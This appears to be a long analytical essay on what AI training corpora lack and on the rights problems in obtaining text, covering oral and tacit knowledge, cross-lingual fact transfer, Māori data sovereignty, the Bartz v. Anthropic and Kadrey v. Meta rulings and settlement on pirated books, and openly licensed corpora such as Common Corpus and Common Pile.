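Tacit knowledge is what people can do or recognise but cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up in 1966 as "we can know more than we can tell". People do put oral knowledge into words, but they pass it on in speech. Digitising more text captures neither, because scanning starts from something already written.

Dennison's examples usually involve both. For centuries the Neeruganti community managed the linked lakes that supplied Bengaluru in southern India. They controlled the flow of water, told farmers which crops suited the year's rain, and cleared silt from the tanks. People who now restore the lakes ask Neeruganti elders for advice because nobody wrote the practice down. An interviewer could record some of that advice, such as which crops to plant after a poor monsoon. But an elder may have to be at the lake to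 teach someone to judge by eye when a tank needs clearing. In another case, an architect hoped to learn how to make a kind of limestone-based brick, but the last artisan who knew the method died before the architect could learn it. A written recipe would have saved part of the method, though perhaps not enough to make a good brick.

Video and sensors can capture some of what text omits. A model trained on footage of a bricklayer might learn things that no manual contains, but someone has to film the work first.

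Writing knowledge down does not guarantee that an AI system will use it. Dennison interviewed a senior leader behind a farming chatbot that serves more than eight million people in Asia and Africa. The chatbot relies mainly on government advice and research literature, and the leader acknowledged that it leaves out local practices that might work. Official sources are easier to defend if a crop fails, and the caution is reasonable because bad advice to eight million farmers could do real damage. An Indian organisation called SEVA has documented more than 8,600 local farming practices by going from village to village, but the obstacle to using them is that nobody will pay to test them. Funders ask SEVA for scientific validation, which it cannot afford without funding.

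### Whether models carry knowledge between languages

A good reply to arguments based on each language's share of the corpus is that a model can learn a fact from English text and state it in Hindi, so the amount of Hindi understates what the model can tell a Hindi speaker. A model also needs far less text to learn a language if it has already learned another. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly supports this reply.

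*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that chatbots answered 79.3 percent of questions about Hindi news correctly, against 88.9 to 91.3 percent for five other regions. Every model did worst on Hindi. Yet the models wrote fluent Hindi and reasoned competently in it, even though the language makes up only 0.2 percent of the main public archive. The paper suggests that the lower scores are partly due to chatbots having trouble finding Hindi pages when they search the web, and partly to the BBC's Hindi service covering more local stories, which models handle badly in every region. The models therefore seem to have learned the language well, but local facts less well.

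Burkert and colleagues found a closer link between text and skill. They had models translate English into 29 other languages and back, and scored how much of the meaning survived. The scores correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, so that logarithm accounts for about three quarters of the variation in a straight-line fit. Languages with more text also tend to get more attention from developers in other ways, so text may not be the only cause. The gap between languages has narrowed with successive models. On a second task, spotting grammatical errors, even the best model scored only 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although linguists had picked the sentences because other models had misjudged them. Neither task measures knowledge of the world, but a model that handles a language badly will also express what it knows badly in that language.

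*Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether models know the same facts in different languages. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions about the wars, leaders, monuments and national parks of nine countries, and asked eight models the same questions in seven languages. If facts carried over fully between languages, a model would score about the same in each. GPT-4 scored 96 percent in English and 88 percent in Hindi on monuments, but 62 percent and 47 percent on leaders' birth years. Mixtral, an openly downloadable model, fell from 89 percent in English to 9 percent in Hindi on birth years. Guessing among four options would yield about 25 percent, so Mixtral was probably failing to answer properly in Hindi as well as failing to recall the year.

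Models often answered questions about a country more accurately in English than in that country's own language. Some also did better on questions about India, China and Japan than on those about Germany or Spain. These results support the reply in one respect, because they show how much English text contains about places where most people speak another language. But most of the tested models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may transfer facts between languages better. The questions also started from lists on English Wikipedia, so each concerned something already documented in English. The test therefore cannot identify what English text lacks, only whether models can give facts documented in English when asked in another language.

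*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examines GPTKB, an attempt to write out everything that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 can state about named things. Its builders asked the model for facts about one subject, in the form of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Reykjavik, country, Iceland". They then asked about each new name in the answers, and repeated the process. This cost more than $14,000 and produced over 100 million statements about 6.1 million people, places and other entities. The auditors had another model check samples of the statements against search results, and it rated 75 percent true and a further 5.5 percent plausible.

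The statements lean heavily towards the English-speaking world. Americans make up 31.5 percent of the recorded nationalities but 4.3 percent of the world's population, while Indians make up 3.6 percent of the nationalities and 18.2 percent of the population. English accounts for 91.5 percent of the content, mostly because the prompts were in English. Ghosh and colleagues followed chains of statements that led from an English entry to one in another language, and found that only 22.6 percent led back to English. For Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew, the figure was under 10 percent. They infer that much of the model's non-English knowledge is stored in separate clusters, which would limit transfer between languages. Another possible explanation is that a question about a Japanese name prompts an answer in Japanese, which then prompts another.

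GPTKB covers only part of what GPT-4.1 knows. In a random sample of 1,000 entities, 60 percent fell under the humanities and none under health or mathematics, although GPT-4.1 can explain diabetes and prove theorems. The method collects facts about named things and does badly on general explanations and skills. GPTKB does show that even a very large stock of facts has a strong geographical slant.

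The reply therefore weakens any inference from "0.2 percent of the pages" to "0.2 percent of the knowledge", but it does not apply to Dennison's stronger examples. A model can transfer a fact from English to Kannada only if some text or recording in its training contained that fact, and none contained the Neeruganti elders' advice. A very capable model might rediscover some of that advice from hydrology and rainfall records, but this would not show that the corpus contained it.

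### Te Hiku Media and the Māori recordings

A gap in coverage can reflect a community's choice to keep control of its data, rather than a lack of collecting. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five iwi (tribes), holds decades of recordings of native speakers. In 2018 it asked the public to read Māori sentences aloud on a website, and within ten days about 2,500 people had recorded more than 300 hours. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition and turned down companies that wanted the data.

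In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. The Whisper paper listed 1,381 hours as Māori and 338 as Hawaiian, without identifying the recordings. Keoni Mahelona and colleagues at Te Hiku responded in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (2023), asking where the audio had come from and who had given OpenAI the right to use it. Outsiders cannot trace the audio or confirm the number of hours. The Whisper paper reports that much of the audio labelled Welsh was English that software had misidentified, and the Māori total could contain similar errors.

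Copyright covers only part of this complaint. A broadcaster normally has rights in its recordings, and the writer of a modern song has rights in the words, but nobody has copyright in the Māori language, its pronunciation or the facts of a family's genealogy. If OpenAI had bought a licence for every hour of audio from the companies that owned the recordings, the copyright problem would be gone, but Te Hiku's objection would remain, because those companies could not speak for the people whose language it is.

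The objection rests on Indigenous data sovereignty, the idea that a people has authority over its knowledge and data about itself, including how others collect and use them. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance set out a version in 2019 as the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). On this view one speaker's consent may not be enough, because a woman who recites her genealogy also discloses that of her relatives, and an elder may have learned a story on condition of telling it only to certain people. Many Māori communities also object because New Zealand schools once punished children for speaking Māori, communities did much of the work of reviving it, and they do not want a foreign company to sell the language back to them.

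Te Hiku releases data and software under what it calls the Kaitiakitanga licence, after the Māori word for guardianship. It says it looks after the data for the people it came from and does not claim to own it. According to Karen Hao's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022), Te Hiku gives access only to organisations that agree to respect Māori values, use the data only in ways the speakers consented to, and pass any benefits back to Māori. It rejected an open licence because large companies have the money and computers to profit from open data, and most Māori speakers do not.

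The licence binds only those who get the data from Te Hiku, not a developer who takes Māori speech from a video site. Who has the right to decide is also an open question, because Māori do not all agree about technology. A guardian that refuses on everyone's behalf also refuses for speakers who would like every phone to understand them. Te Hiku's position is stronger than a bare refusal would be, since it belongs to the iwi of its region and builds tools for speakers itself. A community without engineers would have a harder choice between giving up control of its data and going without such tools.

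These disputes complicate any attempt to improve coverage. SEVA wants people to know about its 8,600 farming practices, so a developer that included them would probably be helping it. Other communities have chosen to keep recordings, remedies or stories to themselves. India's government has also restricted access to written knowledge. Its Traditional Knowledge Digital Library holds many formulations from Indian medicine, including the Siddha tradition that Dennison's father trusted. For many years the government opened the full database only to patent offices, to stop companies from patenting old remedies as new. All of these count as missing text in a coverage figure. A developer that tried to close the gap by collecting whatever it could find would sometimes be taking what people had decided not to publish.

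## Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta: how books were obtained

Unlike knowledge that people never wrote down or chose to withhold, books were published for the public to read, and libraries have catalogued many of them, so one can at least ask what share a developer holds. Two lawsuits in California show how two companies got their books: *Bartz v. Anthropic*, against the maker of the chatbot Claude, and *Kadrey v. Meta*, against the maker of the Llama models. Two judges of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the cases two days apart in June 2025, William Alsup on Bartz in his *Order on Fair Use* and Vince Chhabria on Kadrey in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*. Both orders draw on internal messages and sworn testimony, so they describe the companies' methods in far more detail than developers usually publish.

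Developers want books mainly for their quality. One of Meta's expert witnesses called them "long but consistent". A book keeps one style and structure for hundreds of pages, which helps a model learn to handle long passages. Books are also usually better written than web pages. Anthropic decided that books were the cheapest way to make a first-rate model, and it especially valued the kind of writing "an editor would approve of". Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have managed without books, but it would have had to spend more on alternatives, such as hiring writers to produce good examples.

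### How many books exist

The usual figure for the number of books in the world is 129,864,880. In *Books of the world, stand up and be counted!*, Google engineer Taycher (2010) explained how the company arrived at it. Google gathered almost a billion catalogue records from more than 150 libraries, national catalogues and commercial suppliers. Removing duplicates within each source left about 600 million. Software then grouped the records that seemed to describe the same volume, which left 210 million. Messy catalogues made this difficult. A single Italian edition of *Angels and Demons* had five different numbers in one international catalogue, and publishers had put the same ISBN, the standard book number, on as many as 1,500 different books.

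Google next removed everything that was not a printed and bound volume, including 8 million microforms, 4.5 million audio recordings, 2 million videos and 2 million maps, which left about 146 million volumes. It then subtracted 16 million volumes of periodicals and government documents to reach its final figure of 130 million.

Taycher's published steps do not fully explain how the count fell from 210 million to 146 million. The kinds of items he lists as removed add up to only 16.5 million of the 64 million difference, and he calls the other 47 million or so "other items". Google also repeated the calculation twice a week and got a different answer each time, so the last few digits are meaningless. Weinberger (2010), in *how many books*, assumed that Google was joking with its readers by giving such a precise number. He argued that nobody could settle the number, because every definition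 of a book is arbitrary.

Google's definition suits a company that scans volumes. It counts every edition of *Hamlet* separately and the hardback and paperback of one novel as two books, so there are fewer than 130 million distinct works. But the figure also omits books that no cataloguer recorded and everything published since 2010. It is still good enough for an order of magnitude. The Laboratorium's *GBS* (2010), a blog post from the same week, called 130 million far more than Google had scanned but "not an unmanageably large number". If the average book has 80,000 words, all 130 million would come to about 13 trillion tokens, a tenth of the 2024 estimate for Common Crawl.

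### Seven million copies

Anthropic's stated aim was to collect "all the books in the world". Before it bought any, it downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. If there are about 130 million books in the world, that is a little over 5 percent of them, but the true share is lower because many of the copies were duplicates.

Alsup's order gives a rough idea of the duplication by listing the pirated copies of six books by the three authors who sued. Anthropic had 22 copies of the six books, including five of Andrea Bartz's *The Herd* and five of Charles Graeber's *The Good Nurse*. If every title had that average number of copies, seven million copies would amount to about 1.9 million titles, or 1.5 percent of Google's count. The real share was probably higher, because these were recent books from commercial publishers, which uploaders are more likely to duplicate than an obscure monograph,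 and because some of the copies may have been different editions, which Google would count separately. Meta's downloads also included duplicates, with at least 666 copies of books by thirteen authors.

Anthropic later bought millions of printed books. Some were titles it had already pirated, so the two totals cannot be added together. Its engineers chose only parts of the collection for training, and tested different selections to see which made a better model. Elon Musk has said that AI training had used up "all books ever written." He was not referring to Anthropic in particular, but Anthropic tried to collect every book and seems to have pirated only a few percent of them, and it trained on fewer than it held.

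### Downloading, licensing and buying

In January or February 2021, Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3, a publicly available dataset of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. Meta used Books3 for its early Llama models, along with Project Gutenberg, a free collection of mostly public domain books.

Shadow libraries, websites that distribute copies of books and papers without the rightholders' permission, are much larger. Mann downloaded at least five million copies from one of them, Library Genesis (LibGen), in June 2021. Anthropic took at least two million more from another, the Pirate Library Mirror, in July 2022.

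Meta first tried to buy licences. It discussed spending up to $100 million and approached several major publishers, but only one named a price. It also found that authors, rather than publishers, generally hold the right to license a book for AI training, and no organisation licensed those rights for authors as a group. In October 2022 Meta downloaded LibGen to see whether its books were useful for training, intending to license them if they were. The following spring, after staff raised the matter with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the pirated copies instead. It dropped the negotiations after confirming that LibGen already held most of the books on offer from certain publishers. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, a compilation of several shadow libraries.

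Anthropic's staff had meanwhile become less keen on training on pirated books, "for legal reasons". In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, then let the conversations lapse. His team bought printed books in bulk from distributors and retailers, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages, turned the images into searchable text and threw away the paper. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on this but kept its pirated copies. The purchases show that a lawful source existed for many of the books it had pirated.

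### Alsup's ruling on three uses

Anthropic asked Alsup to rule before trial that its copying was fair use, arguing that it had copied the books for a single purpose, to train models. Alsup instead treated training, scanning and keeping a pirated library as separate uses and applied the four fair use factors to each.

Alsup found that training was fair use. He called it "exceedingly transformative", meaning that its purpose was very different from that of the books. In his view, authors can charge people for getting a copy, but not for remembering the book or drawing on it to write something new. He considered it reasonable to copy whole books because a model needs a huge amount of text and none of the copies reached the public. He assumed for the sake of argument that the models had memorised the books almost word for word. But Anthropic had put filters between the model and its users, and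 the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given anyone an infringing passage. Alsup wrote that the authors would have a different case if it had.

Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, for a narrower reason. Anthropic replaced each printed copy with one digital copy and did not share the file outside the company. The change saved space and made the text searchable, neither of which copyright law reserves to the author. This reasoning would not obviously protect a company that also kept the printed books or shared the scans.

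Alsup ruled that the pirated library was not fair use and that all four factors weighed against Anthropic. The company had planned to store the books "forever" and kept them even after deciding not to train on them. He concluded that it had built a general research library without paying for it. Each download replaced a copy Anthropic could have bought. Buying the same title later did not erase the infringement, although it might reduce the damages.

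Alsup also doubted that any company could justify taking a book from a pirate site when it could have bought one, even if it used the file only to train on it at once and then deleted it. But he wrote that he did not need to decide the case on that basis, since Anthropic had kept everything, so his ruling leaves that question open. He sent the dispute over the pirated library to trial.

### Market dilution, and why Meta still won

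Chhabria agreed that training is highly transformative, but he expected that in most cases it would still be illegal to train on copyrighted works without permission. His main reason was market dilution. A model trained on books can help people produce vast numbers of competing books, which may take sales from the originals even if they copy no passages. He considered market harm the most important of the four factors, because copyright exists to give people a reason to create.

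He expected the harm to vary. Readers who want a famous biography of Lyndon Johnson will still buy it, but lesser-known biographies could lose sales to large numbers of AI-generated ones. Gardening guides, news reports and typical romance novels seemed to him more exposed than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. He thought AI-generated books would have little effect on Agatha Christie's sales but might keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

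Proving dilution in court would be hard. Chhabria wrote that the right comparison is with a world in which language models exist but did not train on copyrighted books. A model trained only on public domain books might also produce thousands of romance novels, and sales lost to those would not count. He thought copyrighted books made models noticeably better at long, creative writing, so some harm would remain, but nobody in the case had measured how much.

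The thirteen authors, among them the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, had based their case on two other kinds of harm. They said Llama could reproduce passages from their books, but neither side's expert could get it to produce more than 50 tokens from any book. They also said Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because an author could claim a lost licence fee for any use, and every fair use defence would then fail on the fourth factor.

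The plaintiffs hardly mentioned dilution. They did not raise it in their complaint or their own motion, although Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) reports that Chhabria repeatedly raised it at the hearing. Meta's expert found no discernible effect on the plaintiffs' sales after Llama 3 came out. The plaintiffs had a short passage in an expert report about AI-generated books appearing on Amazon, but no evidence that Llama could write such books or that those books competed with their own.

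Chhabria therefore ruled for Meta, but stressed that he had not found its training lawful in general. The ruling bound only the thirteen plaintiffs because the case was not a class action. He did not need his theory of dilution to reach this result, and other judges are free to ignore it. The theory may mainly serve as a guide to what evidence future plaintiffs should collect.

The table shows which side each factor favoured.

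| Factor | Alsup: training | Alsup: scanning purchased books | Alsup: pirated library | Chhabria: Meta's copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose and character | Anthropic | Anthropic | Authors | Meta |
| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | Authors | Authors |
| Amount copied | Anthropic | Anthropic | Authors | Meta |
| Effect on the market | Anthropic | Neither | Authors | Meta, for lack of evidence |
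| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use |

### Where the judges disagree

The plaintiffs in Bartz also warned of an explosion of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well, and said that copyright law does not protect authors from competition. Chhabria, in his order two days later, called the comparison "inapt" because one person with a language model could produce countless books in very little time, whereas a child who learns to write may one day produce a few.

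The difference in scale is real but does not fully answer Alsup, who was objecting to the kind of harm. Nobody owns a genre or a style, so authors have always had to compete with rivals who learned from them. Chhabria's better reply is that the model gained its ability to compete through copying protected expression on a huge scale. His approach fits the purpose of copyright well but would be awkward to apply, because whether training was lawful could depend on the genre of each book and on sales figures that exist only after the model is on the market. Authors Alliance, a group for authors who want their work to reach a wide public, described Alsup's analysis as "thoughtful and well-reasoned".

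The judges also disagree about piracy. Alsup treated downloading a book as a separate act that needed its own justification. Chhabria thought the download had to be considered together with its purpose, and was transformative because that purpose was training. In his view, calling it piracy assumes the answer, because a fair use case is meant to decide whether the copying was unlawful. He gave the example of a researcher who downloads books from a shadow library in order to write about shadow libraries, which would almost certainly be fair use. As Chhabria partly conceded, the example helps Meta less because such a researcher has fewer alternatives than a company that could have bought the books.

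The two judges disagreed partly because the facts differed. Anthropic kept books for any use that might come up, whereas the evidence in Kadrey suggested that Meta had downloaded its copies for training. But the judges would probably still have disagreed if Anthropic had trained on every file and then deleted it.

One claim against Meta remained after the ruling. Meta had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which each user downloads pieces of a file from many others and, by default, uploads pieces to them at the same time. The authors alleged that Meta had thereby distributed their books as well as copied them. *Meta wins narrow fair use battle on behalf of AI developers*, a summary by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, notes that Chhabria dismissed separate claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act two days later, and that the shadow-library part of the case would continue.

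### The $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to settle the claims over its pirated library before trial. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval on July 20, 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books.

US law lets courts award damages within a fixed range for each work, without proof of actual loss. Anthropic would have owed about $360 million at the common award of $750 per book, and more than $72 billion at the maximum of $150,000 for deliberate infringement. A court was unlikely to award that much, but the possibility helps explain why Anthropic paid so much over the downloads after winning on training.

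The list of books is much shorter than seven million for reasons besides duplicates. A book had to come from the versions of LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror that Anthropic downloaded, and it needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. It also had to be registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. The registration requirement excluded many foreign books and many whose publishers had never registered them. Several Italian publishers objected. Books that Anthropic had only from Books3 were also excluded, apparently including one by Kirk Wallace Johnson, a plaintiff in the case.

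Rightsholders of the listed books gave up their claims over Anthropic's past downloading, copying and training. They kept any claims about what its models produce and about anything it did on or after August 25, 2025. Owners of unlisted books gave up no claims. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated copies of the listed books. It does not have to delete any models or stop training on scanned books, both of which some objectors had asked for.

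The court received 54 objections or comments and overruled every objection. Rightholders claimed 91.3 percent of the listed books, a very high rate for a class action. *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), from Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad publishing deals, reproduces a calculation of about $3,127 per claimed book after legal fees and expenses. By default, the author and publisher each get half if their contract is still in force. The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and could receive about $21 million.

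Appeals may delay payments to authors. By early September 2026, Writer Beware had reported three. Two came from law firms that wanted a share of the lawyers' fees, and these would not necessarily delay payment. The third, which could cause a longer delay, came from a class member who objected to the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. The court had told her to refile it in the proper form.

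Some rightholders preferred to sue for themselves. The court counted 350 valid requests to leave the settlement, covering 1,802 books. By July, 100 authors and publishers who had opted out had filed a group of joined lawsuits. They include the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel. The court let her opt out late because she had suffered a stroke and could not understand the notice in English. Plaintiffs who go to trial can lose, but at the statutory maximum, damages for 1,802 books would be about $270 million, compared with about $5.4 million under the settlement.

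The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the deal sets no precedent. The settlement shows other developers what Anthropic was willing to pay, but it does not decide whether anyone broke the law. Lachlan Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that, as of November 5, 2026, US courts had not resolved whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

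### Identical texts with different histories

Anthropic had at least four copies of Bartz's novel *The Lost Night*. Three came from pirate collections, and it had bought and scanned at least one. The text was essentially the same in each, but under Alsup's ruling Anthropic could keep the scanned copy and had no right to the pirated ones. A developer can't tell the copies apart from the text, so it has to keep a record of where each file came from.

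Chhabria's approach would make the source matter less. If training excuses the download, a pirated copy has much the same legal standing as a purchased one, as long as the developer uses both only for training. A developer that wants to be safe under either approach still has to know how it got each book and what it did with the copy afterwards.

The pirated books were unusually well labelled, because LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror came with catalogues of titles, authors and ISBNs that lawyers could match to copyright registrations. Without the catalogues, listing 482,460 books and finding their owners would have been much harder. A blogger whose posts are in a web crawl without a name or date would have much more trouble proving ownership. The records of what Anthropic trained on are less clear. The approval order repeats Anthropic's assurance that no part of LibGen or the Pirate Library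 Mirror was in the training corpus of any model it released commercially. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained some models on parts of both. Both statements can be true if Anthropic never released those models. The assurance does not mention Books3. During the lawsuit, Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing what several training mixtures contained, then took it back.

A book can have a record of lawful purchase even if its author never agreed to anything or received any money. When Anthropic bought a used paperback, only the seller was paid. But the author of a pirated book on the settlement list can expect about $1,500 if the publisher takes half.

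## Common Corpus and Common Pile: how much text is free of rights problems

A developer could avoid these disputes by training only on public domain and openly licensed text. The largest collection of such text by token count is Common Corpus, which the Paris company PleIAs assembled from libraries, governments, scientific archives and code repositories. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) reports a total of about 2 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, so Common Corpus would supply about 6 percent of a training set that size.

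This count covers only the text one group gathered, and more free text exists. But parts of Common Corpus come with conditions, and some of its licence labels may be wrong.

### What Common Corpus contains

| Collection | Tokens, in billions | Main contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open Culture | 886 | Digitised books and newspapers |
| Open Government | 407 | Patents, laws, court decisions, company filings |
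| Open Code | 283 | Software under permissive licences |
| Open Science | 281 | Research papers and theses |
| Open Web | 73 | Wikipedia, Wikisource, Stack Exchange, YouTube transcripts |
| Open Semantic | 68 | Facts from the database Wikidata, written out as sentences |

Old US newspapers and US patents each supply about 200 billion tokens, together a fifth of the corpus. English accounts for 48 percent of the tokens, French for 14 percent and German for 6 percent. The corpus has 36 billion tokens of Latin but fewer than half a billion of Hindi. Libraries' choices about what to scan skew open text, and most of these libraries are in Europe and the United States.

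About 1.14 trillion tokens in Common Corpus, or 57 percent, carry a public domain label. Deciding whether a book qualifies takes research because copyright ends at different times in different countries. For authors from outside the United States, Langlais and colleagues treat a work as public domain 70 years after the author's death, so they need the author's name and date of death, and they look up missing details in Wikidata. If they cannot identify the author, or if the work is a newspaper, they accept only publications from before 1884. For American authors, they count 95 years from publication. Many later American works are also in the public domain because nobody renewed their copyright, but they left these out for lack of legal expertise.

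They apply these rules mainly to material that no established library has already vouched for. Some newspaper collections run much later than 1884: the German one to 1957, the American one to 1963 and a pan-European one to 1990. The label on these collections presumably depends on the libraries having checked the rights properly.

### Common Pile, Harvard's books and the Dutch corpus

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a mainly English collection from 30 sources. The raw collection is 7.6 terabytes, nearly two thirds of it computer code, most of which was later filtered out. The cleaned version is 1.84 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens at four bytes each. Patents make up 36 percent of the cleaned version and research papers 19 percent. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that about half of the raw collection has been written since 2020, although much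 of that recent material may be code.

Harvard Library began letting Google scan its books in 2006. For *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) retrieved the scans from Google and released the text of 983,004 volumes, about 242 billion tokens. That is less than 1 percent of the 130 million books Google counted worldwide. In the full scanned collection, which is slightly larger, 44 percent of the text is English, 17 percent German and 14 percent French. Of the volumes with a usable date, 89 percent appeared between 1820 and 1920. The average volume has about 246,000 tokens. If all 130 million books were that long, they would hold some 32 trillion tokens, compared with 13 trillion if the average book had 80,000 words.

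Cargnelutti and colleagues checked each book's copyright status by looking up its barcode in the database of HathiTrust, a library consortium that keeps copies of the same scans. They kept the books that HathiTrust lists as public domain, including some that are in the public domain only in the United States and may still be under copyright elsewhere. At launch, they offered the text only for noncommercial use, to people who accepted their terms and left contact details. A company therefore could not use this copy to train a commercial model, even though the books have no known US copyright. It could scan another library's copies of the same titles instead.

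The Dutch research organisation TNO is leading work on GPT-NL, a publicly funded language model. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes the part of the model's training text that anyone can download. This part has 36 billion tokens of Dutch, 207 billion of English, 48 billion of mostly German and Danish text, and 232 billion of code. Ordinary Dutch writing with a clear licence is evidently hard to find, since documents from municipal councils make up 39 percent of the Dutch text. Software produced another fifth by translating YouTube transcripts into Dutch and turning Wikidata entries into sentences.

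Adding the sizes of these collections would overstate the total, because they share much of their text. About 470 billion of GPT-NL's 524 billion public tokens come from Common Corpus. Common Pile and Common Corpus both include US patents and court decisions, books from the Library of Congress, Wikipedia, and code from the same archive. Harvard's books may also overlap with the scanned books in either collection.

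None of these corpora contains all the free text that exists, and nobody has a good estimate of the total. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) reports 154.56 billion tokens of openly licensed German from 41 sources, while Common Corpus has 112 billion tokens of German. Different tokenizers may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Cargnelutti and colleagues are talking to other libraries that worked with Google and hope to release millions more books. Four million more volumes of the same average length as Harvard's would add about a trillion tokens, if they did not duplicate books already collected. Langlais and colleagues describe an "open data paradox" in which large bodies of open text are hard to find online and mostly absent from the leading training corpora.

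### Why most web pages are hard to classify

In most countries, copyright applies as soon as someone writes a text down, so a web page without a licence notice is normally protected. Most pages have no usable notice. To find openly licensed pages, a developer has to search for licence statements, and Kandpal and colleagues found that software does this badly. Many sites show their Creative Commons licence as an image, which a text search misses. Others have contradictory notices, such as "All rights reserved / CC-BY", or non-standard wording, such as "MIT-ish terms". A notice may also cover only part of the page. A blogger may credit one openly licensed photograph in an article that is not openly licensed, and a site's footer may give the licence for its icons.

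Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl releases for pages with a Creative Commons marker, then checked by hand the 1,000 domains that supplied the most text. Only 537 of them applied an open licence to all their text. After cleaning, these 537 domains yielded about 14.5 billion tokens, roughly 0.01 percent of the 130 trillion that Epoch AI estimated for all of Common Crawl. The true share of openly licensed text must be higher, because the researchers used about half of the available crawls, kept only English and discarded every domain outside the top 1,000. A developer who trusted the markers would also have taken in text from the other 463 domains, which did not apply an open licence to all their text.

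Van Oort and colleagues used a more careful program, which records where on the page a licence appears and whether it conflicts with another. It found 2.76 billion tokens of Dutch under some Creative Commons licence in seven crawls. Only 37 million words were left after the team applied their own rules and checked the larger sites by hand. Wrong labels account for only part of this drop, because the team also removed sites whose licences were genuine but too restrictive for their purpose, and smaller sites they did not have time to check.

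### How false licence labels spread

Someone who copies a text can attach a licence they have no right to grant. Kandpal and colleagues call this "license laundering". For example, they found and removed wikis full of song lyrics and transcripts under open licences. Once a false label is online, software copies it into the next dataset along with the text.

*Agaram 2.5B* describes one such case. Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, under a licence that forbids commercial use. Someone translated it into Tamil and published the translation under GPL-3.0, a software licence that allows commercial use. The developers of the Tamil model trained on the whole translation and noted the conflict between the licences when they audited their data.

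Licences for whole collections cause the same confusion as Common Crawl's terms of use. Dolma and FineWeb (a widely used filtered version of Common Crawl) carry the Open Data Commons Attribution licence, which covers each collection but not the documents in it.

The two largest open collections differ in which licence labels they accept. Common Corpus includes 192 billion tokens from OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific papers that lists a licence for each one. These tokens make up two thirds of its science collection and almost a tenth of the whole corpus. Common Pile excludes OpenAlex because Kandpal and colleagues consider its licence information unreliable. They also rejected the YouTube transcripts in Common Corpus, which cover about two million videos that uploaders had marked as openly licensed. Instead, they hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that publish their own material and transcribed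 1.1 million videos. Neither paper gives an error rate for OpenAlex or YouTube, so the number of wrongly labelled tokens in Common Corpus is unknown.

Hand-checking also misses some problems. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that a US government report in the public domain may quote a copyrighted book, and that some owners may have changed their licences since the team gathered the text in late 2024.

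### Why GPT-NL leaves out Wikipedia

Wikipedia's licence, CC BY-SA, requires adaptations to carry the same terms, a condition called share-alike. This matters for training only if a model counts as an adaptation of its training text. Van Oort and colleagues say the law is unclear, but that a model might count because training text shapes the numbers that make it up and because models sometimes memorise passages. If a court ruled that it did, a company that had trained on Wikipedia might have to release its model under the same licence. GPT-NL is meant for commercial use, so its developers excluded all share-alike text.

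*Agaram 2.5B* takes the opposite view, that a model is not a copy or adaptation of a dataset, but calls this "a position, not a settled legal question". Common Pile and the German Commons both accept share-alike text. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) sides with the Dutch developers. Where an article's licence statements conflict, it follows the most restrictive one. A version of the model trained on all the articles stays private because 1,226 of them had restrictive terms or no stated licence. But the public version started from an earlier model whose training abstracts nobody had checked one by one.

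Leaving out share-alike text would remove only 75 billion tokens from Common Corpus, or less than 4 percent. But developers value this text highly. Kandpal and colleagues repeated their best sources several times during training. As a result, share-alike text from the Wikimedia sites and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, made up 22 percent of their model's training text, counting repeats.

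Van Oort and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with Wikidata, whose owners have given up their rights in it. A script turned each entry into a Dutch sentence, such as one stating that Willem-Alexander has the title Prince of Orange. Microsoft's Phi-4 model then reworded the sentences. Phi-4 has a permissive licence, but a model's licence does not settle the rights in the text it was trained on. Kandpal and colleagues avoid model-written text because it is unclear whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

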